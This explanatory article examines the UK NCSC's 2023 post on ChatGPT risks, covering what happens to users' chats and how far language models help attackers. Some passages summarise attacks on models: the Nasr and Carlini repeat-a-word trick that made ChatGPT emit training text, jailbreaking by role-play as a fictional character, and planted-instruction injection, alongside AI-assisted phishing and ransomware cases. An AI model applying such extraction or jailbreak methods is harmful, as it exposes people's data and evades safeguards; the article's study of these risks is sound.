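# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 post "ChatGPT and large language models: what's the risk?"

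## What the NCSC published in March 2023

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that advises the public and organisations on cyber security. On 14 March 2023 it published a short post on its website about the risks of large language models (LLMs) and of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the US company OpenAI had released in November 2022. An LLM is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and write. The post, an early government statement on the subject, dealt mainly with what happens to the text people submit and how far LLMs help criminals.

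*ChatGPT and large language models: what's the risk?* is aimed at cyber security professionals, the public sector and large organisations. It is signed by David C, the NCSC's Technical Director for Platforms Research, and Paul J, its Technical Director for Data Science Research. The NCSC does not publish surnames, as TechFinitive noted in *AI chatbots a security risk due to LLMs*. In the subtitle, David C and Paul J ask whether "loose prompts" sink ships, a play on "loose lips sink ships", the American wartime slogan against careless talk (a prompt is the text a user gives the model). They spend more words on what people type into chatbots than on how criminals might use them.

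ChatGPT was then 104 days old. OpenAI had released it on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025), and it had gained 100 million users within two months, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (*Does ChatGPT pose a cyber threat?*). Among its competitors, Google had announced a chatbot called Bard and Meta had released a model called LLaMA. Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in January and was building the technology into its Bing search engine, according to *ChatGPT* (2023), by the EU's police agency, Europol. The NCSC's head, Cameron (2023), said in a speech that year that the agency had worked on AI for years before the hype.

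OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, the day the post appeared. Willison (2023) quoted the announcement in a blog entry of that date, and OpenAI's *GPT-4* lists the first version as gpt-4-0314. David C and Paul J do not mention the new model, but three of their points about LLMs in general also applied to it. OpenAI conceded that the model still made up facts, could be "overly gullible in accepting obvious false statements from a user", and did not learn from its experience. GPT-4 did score 40 per cent higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy.

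### How a language model works

David C and Paul J explain that, during training, an algorithm processes a huge amount of text, typically scraped from the open internet, and turns the relationships between words into a probability model. When someone gives the model a prompt, it returns an answer based on those probabilities. They add that nobody can filter all the offensive or false content out of so much text, so some is likely to end up in the model.

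Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text, kept 570 gigabytes after filtering, and added books, Wikipedia and another collection of web pages. The filter kept pages that resembled a set of high-quality texts, which removes a lot of junk but cannot separate true sentences from well-written false ones.

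Training produces numbers called weights or parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. A model can memorise passages of its training text, but it holds no searchable store of documents, so David C and Paul J's phrase "the data in its model" is slightly imprecise. To produce an answer, the program computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks a piece, adds it to the end and repeats. If a passage introduces Alice's friend Bob and breaks off after "Alice went to visit her friend", a good model will give "Bob" a high probability.

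A finished model is static, and the post names two ways to adapt it. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which changes the model's weights. For example, a council that wants replies to residents in its own style could train the model on several thousand past letters, each paired with the answer its staff sent. The model would then write in that style without any letters in the prompt. The post's other method, prompt augmentation, means putting background material into the prompt. The same council could paste its parking policy above a resident's question and ask for an answer that takes the policy into account. The model would use the policy only in that conversation, and its weights would not change.

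Text in a prompt can still change the output considerably. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on passages with the last word missing. It supplied the right word 76.2 per cent of the time with no examples in the prompt and 86.4 per cent with some solved examples, using the same weights in both cases. The difference between fine-tuning and prompting matters a good deal for confidentiality, because fine-tuning can leave traces of a document in the model itself, whereas a pasted document remains only in the prompt and with whoever keeps a copy of it.

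The post leaves out the fine-tuning that turned OpenAI's model into a chatbot. After its first round of training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI (2022) explained how it had fine-tuned the model when it launched ChatGPT. Trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company fine-tuned the model on them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and adjusted the chatbot towards higher scores. ChatGPT's answers therefore reflect those trainers' preferences as well as the statistics of web text.

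David C and Paul J incorrectly write that ChatGPT is based on GPT-3, the 2020 model. OpenAI had said at launch that it made the chatbot from a model in the later GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022, and AIwire (2022) reported this that December. The error doesn't affect advice about what to type into a chatbot.

The two directors' other error is to describe LLaMA as a model "for scientific papers". Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented a general-purpose model, which Meta offered to researchers case by case under a noncommercial licence. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that scientific papers made up 2.5 per cent of the training mix and general web pages 82 per cent. The directors may have misread "for researchers", or they may have had in mind Galactica, a Meta model of November 2022. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) reports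 that 83 per cent of that model's training text came from papers.

This second error hid useful evidence about cost from the post's readers. David C and Paul J warn that an organisation is likely to find hosting its own model "highly expensive". But Touvron and colleagues had just reported that a mid-sized LLaMA model ran on a single graphics processor and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The warning was reasonable in March 2023 because Meta's licence ruled out business use, but the LLaMA results were good evidence that the cost would not stay high.

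### The flaws and the two questions

David C and Paul J write that LLMs are "not magic" and have some serious flaws. The first is hallucination, in which a model may present a false statement as fact. OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it launched ChatGPT. It said the problem was hard to fix because the scoring stage of training had no source of truth, and because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

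The NCSC next says that the models can be biased, and gullible when asked leading questions. Brown and colleagues had already measured bias in GPT-3. They gave it openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83 per cent of them a male word was the more likely continuation. The NCSC also lists toxic output, which users can coax from a model. Europol's experts collected several ways of doing so, including asking ChatGPT to answer as a fictional character. The post mentions "injection attacks", in which a model follows instructions planted in its input, but does not explain the term.

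The remaining item, the computing power and data needed to train an LLM from scratch, differs from the others because it harms no user directly. By Touvron and colleagues' figures, training the largest LLaMA model occupied 2,048 processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. The expense matters for security because few organisations could afford it, so most people who wanted to use an LLM had to send their text to someone else's.

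The first of the post's two main questions is whether an LLM will reveal what users tell it. David C and Paul J say that the model does not learn from prompts as it answers them, but the company that runs it can read and keep them. They distinguish public LLMs, which anyone can use over the internet and whose operator receives every query, from private LLMs, which a cloud provider runs for a customer under contract or an organisation runs on its own machines. They advise against putting sensitive material into public LLMs, but say private ones may be suitable for it, subject to the provider's terms or, for a self-hosted model, a security assessment. The second question is whether LLMs make life easier for cyber criminals. In the near term, David C and Paul J expect more convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up information or access) and expect some attackers to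 try techniques unfamiliar to them. They see little risk of novices writing advanced malware.

David C and Paul J discuss falsehood only as inaccurate text in the training data and mistakes in the model's output. They don't discuss people using LLMs to spread false stories deliberately, although summaries of the post often list misinformation among its risks. Brown and colleagues had already put misinformation first in their list of possible misuses in 2020, before spam and phishing. David C and Paul J probably left it out because they cover only "some cyber security aspects" of the technology, and disinformation campaigns arguably fall outside that scope. They also don't discuss how LLMs might help defenders, apart from a closing mention of "opportunities" that later posts would cover. Slaughter and May, summarising the post for clients, added a commercial concern of their own, that a chatbot's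 output might infringe someone's intellectual property.

### How the press read it

Reporters drew opposite impressions from the post. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat* and Digital Watch's *Is ChatGPT making cybercrime accessible to the masses?* both led with the low risk from unskilled attackers. TechRadar's headline was *The NCSC warns of the dangers of ChatGPT*. Computer Weekly included both the warning and the reassurance in its headline, *NCSC warns over AI language models but rejects cyber alarmism*.

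Parts of the post support both the reassuring and the alarmed reading. The reassuring reading rests on the sentence about a "low risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware", and on the post's view that LLMs mostly save time for people who are already experts. It could also have drawn on the post's advice that organisations should let staff experiment, which came when, as TechRadar mentioned, JP Morgan was restricting its employees' use of ChatGPT. The alarmed reading rests on the statement that there are "undoubtedly risks involved in the unfettered use of public LLMs", and on the passage about criminals who might carry out attacks they could not otherwise manage.

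Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar both went further than the post. Infosecurity Magazine reported a low risk of ChatGPT "effectively democratizing cybercrime for the masses", which is a far broader claim than one about highly capable malware. TechRadar inferred an increased risk of more sophisticated attacks and left out the NCSC's caveat that a chatbot's half-correct advice might get the criminal caught sooner. It also turned a recommendation about public LLMs into a rule against sharing confidential information anywhere online. Computer Weekly's account is the fullest of the four, but it added its own example of a user who commits insider trading by asking for investment advice. GRIP's *NCSC urges caution over the embrace of Large Language Models* used the word "proportionality", which probably fits the post best.

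### Other official statements of 2023

Europol published its report on 27 March, 13 days after the NCSC. Specialists from across the agency had tried out criminal uses of GPT-3.5 in workshops, and later found that all of them still worked on GPT-4. The report covers fraud, impersonation and social engineering first, then terrorism, propaganda and disinformation, and then cybercrime. The NCSC's opening concern, what operators do with users' conversations, appears near the end as an unanswered question. The report's footnotes do not cite the NCSC. Its technical background wrongly gives 45 terabytes as the size of ChatGPT's training set, which is Brown and colleagues' figure for GPT-3's web text before filtering.

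Europol's tone was also darker than the NCSC's. *Europol sounds alarm about criminal use of ChatGPT, sees grim outlook* (Reuters, 2023) took the phrase "grim outlook" from Europol's own text. The two agencies' views on novices differ less than they seem to, and both can be true because they concern different tools. Europol thought that people without technical knowledge had gained a great deal, but it meant help with basic tools such as fake login pages and malicious scripts in office documents. David C and Paul J applied their "low risk" to highly capable malware.

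Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) followed on 3 May with *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), a paper for industry and public authorities that sets out the opportunities before the risks. In a statement to the German parliament, BSI also listed attacks on the models themselves: hidden instructions in the input, tampering with training data, and the extraction of confidential information. In July, it published a separate warning about hidden instructions, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023).

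The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance of the same month, *Generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), also puts uses first, including the detection of ransomware and other threats. The Centre's *The threat from large language model text generators*, published in January 2024 and based on information up to June 2023, covers the subject missing from the NCSC's post. According to DWW's *Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes assessment on large language model text*, the Centre called LLMs a growing threat to Canada's information ecosystem.

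That spring, according to a note Slaughter and May added to their summary, the UK's Information Commissioner issued questions for developers and users of generative AI, and Italy's data protection regulator banned ChatGPT over privacy and security concerns. The NCSC's later guide, *AI and cyber security*, links to the post and repeats almost word for word its sentence on why nobody can filter all the training data.

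## What happens to the text a user submits

A query to ChatGPT does not change the model's weights. If a lawyer pastes in a draft contract and a rival firm asks about the same deal a minute later, the rival's answer comes from the same model that existed before the lawyer's query. Many early users worried that ChatGPT would learn a secret from one person's query and include it in answers to others. David C and Paul J write that there is some cause for concern, "but not for the reason many consider".

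The app sends the lawyer's text to OpenAI's computers. It also sends the earlier messages in the conversation, because the model keeps nothing between replies. After the model answers, OpenAI stores the exchange. David C and Paul J warn that the operator, its partners or its contractors may read stored queries, and that the operator will "almost certainly" use them to develop its service or model at some point. The contract could therefore influence a later model, months after the conversation.

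The NCSC also says that hackers could steal the stored copy, someone could leak it, or, more likely, the operator could accidentally make it public. A company with a different approach to privacy could also buy the operator and get the old chats. The post doesn't mention court orders, which have since forced OpenAI to hand over millions of chats.

### Questions that reveal something by themselves

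A query can reveal sensitive information even if it contains no confidential data. David C and Paul J give the example of a chief executive who asks "how best to lay off an employee?" The words alone reveal nothing, and they contain no names or account numbers for software to strip out. But if the account belongs to the head of a firm with six staff, anyone who sees the question and its date learns that one of the six may be about to lose their job.

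The NCSC also advises readers to consider what someone could work out from several queries made under one login. Suppose the same chief executive asks about notice periods for a finance director on Monday, then asks on Thursday when a company must tell its lenders about an error in its accounts. Either question alone could come from a student, but together, under one name and in one week, they suggest that the accounts are wrong and the finance director is leaving.

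The NCSC advises users "not to include sensitive information in queries to public LLMs" and not to submit queries "that would lead to issues were they made public". The chief executive's question arguably follows the first recommendation but clearly breaks the second. The second is easier to apply, because users only have to imagine the query being published and don't need to know how the operator stores it.

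David C and Paul J advise organisations to let staff experiment, provided this does not put organisational data at risk. A firm could, for instance, let staff try a public chatbot on published or invented documents. In May 2023, after engineers had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT, Samsung instead banned such tools on company devices.

### Who reads the chats

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

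OpenAI had disclosed the practice in its policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that both Google's and OpenAI's policies described human review and told users not to enter anything they would not want others to see. Few users seem to have realised this. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Two users soon filed a proposed class action over review by "strangers", according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in an earlier privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the user had consented by accepting terms that mention disclosure to third parties. That argument seems to support the NCSC's advice to read the terms before asking sensitive questions.

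OpenAI's current help page lists four reasons its staff or service providers may open a chat: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out only of the last.

### What operators keep and reuse

King and colleagues examined 28 policy documents from six US developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its written policies don't cover this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova.

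| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | How long it keeps ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | No fixed limit |
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2025 | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training |
| Google | Yes | 18 months unless the user changes it; three years for chats that staff have reviewed |
| Meta | Yes | No fixed limit |
| Microsoft | Yes | A limited period |
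| OpenAI | Yes | No fixed limit |

Beyond these six, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) lists xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu as training on users' input by default. David C and Paul J were right that providers would "almost certainly" use queries to develop their services or models.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out of training covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, OpenAI does not train on what business customers submit, and King and colleagues found that this exclusion was typical. An employee who uses a personal account for work therefore gives up a protection that the employer may already be paying for.

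Chatbots have also gained memory since 2023. King and colleagues found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered chatbots that carry details from one conversation into the next. The feature was on by default in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The operator saves facts about a user and supplies them to the model when that user returns, which works like automatic prompt augmentation. The model's weights stay the same, so the NCSC's explanation still holds and one user's memories do not pass to another.

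Memory worsens the problem of several queries under one login, because the service now gathers scattered details. Someone who gets into the account could ask ChatGPT for them. ChatGPT can also use memories when it writes search queries, so a detail from an old chat may reach an outside search company. Users can avoid creating memories by using a temporary chat, which OpenAI also leaves out of training, but the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

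### Whether private text can come back out of a model

A chat can reach a stranger through a later model only if the operator trains that model on it and the model reproduces it. Models do reproduce some of their training text. In 2023 the computer scientists Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word for ever. It sometimes stopped after a while and printed passages from its training data, a few of which contained people's contact details. The team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word with about $200 of queries.

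The team identified those passages by matching them against text from the web, so the experiment did not show that users' chats can leak in this way. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data. A contract that one lawyer pasted into a chat once is unlikely to be memorised, though even a small risk may be too high for a password.

Operators try to prevent such leaks, but outsiders can't easily judge how well they succeed. The software developer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recalls asking someone at OpenAI whether a secret access key from one person's session could surface in another's. The person said the company takes great pains to prevent this but didn't describe how. Willison also asks whether a competitor could learn a company's plans from a later model. That would be harder to block, since a filter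 for exact wording would miss a plan expressed in different words.

A dispute in September 2026 concerned this looser kind of influence. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked for almost a year on the equations of fluid flow, and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its own system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about those equations. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) said that neither the company's researchers nor its AI agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. The company added that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

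Buckmaster had asked OpenAI about training and received no answer, but stressed that this was not an accusation. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI went further the next evening and called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes 15 August, when, by Willison's account, the pair made their breakthrough, but not the earlier months of drafts. OpenAI also says the proofs differ significantly, which is some evidence against copying. No public evidence shows that the drafts helped OpenAI, but Buckmaster and Alpöge cannot check, and neither can anyone else who sends unpublished work to a public model.

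### Leaks and accidents

David C and Paul J's warning about accidental exposure came true within a week. On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI's servers kept user information in a cache and fetched it over shared connections, which returned answers in the same order as requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the next request could receive that answer instead. This usually caused an error, but if the data happened to be of the expected type, the server treated it as valid and showed it to the wrong person.

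Some users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The same fault may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2 per cent of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI thought that extremely few people's data actually reached someone else. But a conversation's title alone can do harm, as in the example of the chief executive's question.

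DeepSeek made a worse mistake by leaving one of its databases open to anyone on the internet, without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in January 2025. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. Neither OpenAI's fault nor DeepSeek's involved a break-in, which fits the NCSC's view that accidents are the more likely danger.

Users have also published chats without meaning to. ChatGPT let people share a conversation through a link. King and colleagues note that OpenAI made some of these chats available to search engines until a public backlash led it to remove the feature. They found that Amazon also opened shared Nova chats to search engines without the user's name, though details in a chat, such as an employer or an illness, could still identify the user.

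The last risk on the NCSC's list is that an operator's privacy practices could change after it is sold, but they can also change without a sale. Anthropic used to train on chats only if users explicitly agreed. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out, and the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) warned that people who missed the change would also lose the old 30-day deletion period. A user who reads the terms only once, before asking a first sensitive question, could therefore miss a later change.

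### Court orders

On 7 November 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations and other plaintiffs suing it for copyright infringement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and did not include business customers' chats. In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the infringement claims.

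A district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court thought three safeguards were sufficient: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI retains, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the material. The judge also observed that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output.

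Courts can also stop an operator from deleting chats. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted, and OpenAI had to do so until September. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the user's account.

Removing names gives no protection when a case concerns one person. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a California judge has ordered the publication of the chats of the person who carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. Few people will object to that disclosure, but the same legal powers reach ordinary users. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence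 in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that police, companies and opponents in civil suits can seek such records.

Operators could reduce this exposure by storing less, but they need some records to catch misuse. An operator that erased every chat immediately could not trace a fraud back to the accounts behind it. Stored queries can also help people investigate cyber attacks. King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Keeping a copy for 30 days seems reasonable for detecting abuse. Indefinite retention is harder to justify for users whom nobody suspects, because the archive that a thief could steal or a court could demand keeps growing, while old chats probably become less useful for spotting current abuse.

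### Private models

David C and Paul J suggest questions for organisations that want a cloud provider's private LLM to ask about the data they use for fine-tuning or prompt augmentation. The questions are whether the provider's researchers or partners can access the data, and in what form; whether the provider shares it separately or combined with other organisations' data; and when the provider's employees may view queries.

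These are still the right questions. The type of contract matters, since business chats are excluded from both default training and the 20 million conversations. The court cases suggest two more questions: how long the provider keeps queries, and what it will do if a court demands them. The National Law Review advises customers to settle both in the contract, because they will have little leverage later if it doesn't mention them.

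Hosting a model privately keeps the text away from an outside operator. David C and Paul J expected this to be "highly expensive", but organisations now have many more models to choose from. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2025 DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu offered the weights of their leading models for private hosting, while Google and xAI offered the weights of less powerful ones.

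The cost of running a model depends largely on its size, because its weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 26 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre processor. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 6.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop computer. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it needs about 670 gigabytes, which requires a server with several of the largest processors. Such a server typically costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

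"Highly expensive" is therefore out of date for a firm that wants to summarise letters or sort documents with a small model, but still fair for one that wants close to the best available performance, especially if the server would sit idle at night.

David C and Paul J call for a security assessment of self-hosted models, with attention to infrastructure and the data supply chain. This advice has become more important as hosting has become cheaper. An organisation that runs its own model takes over the operator's duties and could leave a database open, as DeepSeek did. The chief executive's question about laying off an employee would then be stored in logs that the firm's own IT staff may be able to read.

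## How much a language model helps an attacker

LLMs can help people write malware, and by March 2023 researchers had published what David C and Paul J call "incredible demonstrations" of this. The NCSC's second main question is how much difference this help makes to a criminal. Analysts call that difference uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do, or how much faster, with an AI system than with only search engines, tutorials and the malware that criminals sell to one another.

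### The cost of checking

David C and Paul J's argument about malware is mainly about an expert's time. A model writes code in seconds, but someone then has to find out whether the code works and repair it. The model saves time only if

*prompting + checking + correcting < writing from scratch*

The NCSC thought that simple tasks passed this test in early 2023 but complex ones did not. The hours in the table below are invented to show how the same expert can either save or lose time by using a model.

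| Task | From scratch | Prompting | Checking | Correcting | Total with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple program | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Complex malware, weak model | 100 | 10 | 45 | 65 | 120 |
| Complex malware, better model | 100 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |

The expert loses 20 hours on the complex job with the weak model, even though the first draft took moments, but saves 50 hours with the better one. David C and Paul J wrote that this trade-off "will change as LLMs improve".

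David C and Paul J say that LLMs suit experts because "the expert can validate the LLM's output". A novice can't do this, and an LLM's code looks convincing whether or not it is right. David C and Paul J don't spell out what this means for novices, but it is presumably why they put the risk of a less skilled attacker writing highly capable malware at "low". Comparing only the hours an attacker needs with and without an LLM would miss this problem and suggest that novices gain the most, because a novice could never write complex malware from scratch.

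A weak point in the argument is that novices can also check code by running it and pasting any error message back into the chatbot. This was slow in 2023, and it catches only faults that are visible when the program runs. The argument also covers only malware that novices write. They could already buy malware, so a low risk from what they write is little evidence of how dangerous they are overall.

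David C and Paul J were more worried about attackers getting advice from LLMs. An attacker who has broken into a network and got stuck might ask an LLM what to do next, and so try techniques they had never used. The answer might be only partly right, particularly on a niche topic, in which case it could get the attacker caught sooner. The LLM's operator would also probably keep a record of the questions, which is a deterrent unless the attacker runs a model on their own computer.

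### Phishing

The NCSC's firmest prediction was that LLMs would produce more convincing phishing emails, including in languages the attacker writes badly. Checking the output is hardly a problem here, because LLMs are best at writing fluent prose and the sender loses almost nothing if an email fools nobody.

In 2023, IBM's security team sent phishing emails to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company as a test. Half received an email written by IBM's specialists and half received one written by ChatGPT. The specialists' email got clicks from 14 per cent of recipients, compared with 11 per cent for ChatGPT's. But the specialists took about 16 hours to write theirs, while producing ChatGPT's took five minutes and five prompts, and a criminal would accept a slightly lower click rate to save that much time.

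A year later the specialists' lead had gone. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looked up each target online and wrote a personal email, and tried it on 101 people. They compared four kinds of email:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person making corrections | 56% |

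The gap between 12 and 54 per cent mostly reflects the difference between generic and personal emails, rather than the effect of AI. The comparison with human experts matters more, and the AI did as well as they did. Human correction added almost nothing, so this task no longer needed much checking. But with only about 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could be wrong by about 20 percentage points.

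Newer trials have found much lower click rates. In September 2025 Reuters, working with Heiding, sent chatbot-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers in the United States, and about 11 per cent clicked. The trial did not compare these with emails written by people. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, has repeatedly tested AI against its own staff by sending phishing emails from both to its customers' employees. The AI drew 31 per cent fewer clicks than the staff in 2023 but 24 per cent more in March 2025, when about 2.8 per cent of recipients clicked on the AI's emails and 2.3 per cent on the staff's. Hoxhunt has an interest in alarming results, but its low click rates come from people who get regular training, and they are probably a better guide to a well-run office than Heiding's 54 per cent.

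These trials support the prediction that LLMs would make phishing more convincing, at least for attackers who write worse than IBM's specialists. They provide little evidence about foreign languages, since Heiding's participants, for example, received emails in English. They also do not show how much successful crime has resulted. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing, but the figure does not separate AI-written emails from the rest.

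### Novices with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of the claim about novices. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the study from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted cyber security challenges, including three complete attacks on test systems. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI.

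Most of the differences in how often participants completed a whole attack with and without AI were too small to rule out chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences could also be due to chance.

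AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or perhaps just the motivation to carry on. This finding is close to David C and Paul J's prediction that attackers would try unfamiliar techniques.

The trial fits the 2023 post's conclusion better than its reasoning. Nearly everyone failed at the harder attacks, as one would expect if novices posed a low risk of producing anything highly capable. But if novices' inability to check the model's output were the main obstacle, technical participants should have gained more than novices, and on the easiest attack they appear to have gained less.

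A statistically insignificant result in a trial of this size is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the participants were novices, 30 with AI and 30 without. The margin of error on the gap between the two groups would be about 25 percentage points either way, so a real effect of 18 points could easily go undetected. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, so those could not show much uplift. Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40 per cent of that group needed three or more follow-ups. Most importantly, the trial used models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and current models are much better at hacking.

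Some novices have made malware with a chatbot's help. In May 2024 Japanese police arrested a 25-year-old man with no IT background who had used several chatbots to create ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay). He received a suspended sentence, and police found no victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which someone in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have built or debugged the difficult parts without Claude.

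The British case is a clear exception to "low risk", and the seller's customers needed even less skill. But the cases are hard to compare with the trial. Police and AI companies report the people who had some success, and nobody counts those who soon gave up. The trial counted all its volunteers, but they probably had less time and less to gain than criminals do.

In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI in September 2026, George Balston cites a Google report on criminals who were preparing mass attacks through a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to develop the exploit. This shows that criminals use AI for difficult work, but it doesn't settle how much AI helps an attacker, because these criminals may already have been experts.

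### The NCSC's assessments of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, the NCSC replaced the post's general remarks with a formal forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers up to 2025. On its scale, "uplift" alone ranks above "moderate uplift" and below "significant uplift".

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists |
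|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The row on phishing confirms the 2023 prediction. The row on malware is harder to interpret because it shows more uplift for novices than for organised criminals, while according to the text of the same assessment, any limited uplift will "highly likely" go only to attackers who are already capable. Perhaps the table refers to basic tools and the text to advanced ones. Either way, the text is consistent with the 2023 argument, because it includes the prediction that malware development will "continue to rely on human expertise".

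The row on movement through a network differs from the post. David C and Paul J had singled out the attacker already inside a network as someone an LLM might help, but ten months later the NCSC expected novices to get no help with moving through one. However, the NCSC explicitly assumed that AI would make no transformative breakthrough in the forecast period.

In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis from phishing to software flaws. The NCSC expected the most significant development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit these flaws. The time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Novices would gain "from a low base", largely because skilled criminals would sell them AI tools as a service. Novices who bought these tools would not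 have to check the AI's output themselves, because the seller would do it.

The NCSC also judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and wrote that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 per cent, and the NCSC warned that technical surprise was likely.

### Models that check their own work

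The surprise came from AI agents, in which a model uses software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human direction at each step. An agent can run the code it has written, read the error, change the code and try again. Checking and correcting the code now takes computing time instead of an expert's time. The person giving the instructions doesn't need to understand the code, as long as success is easy to recognise.

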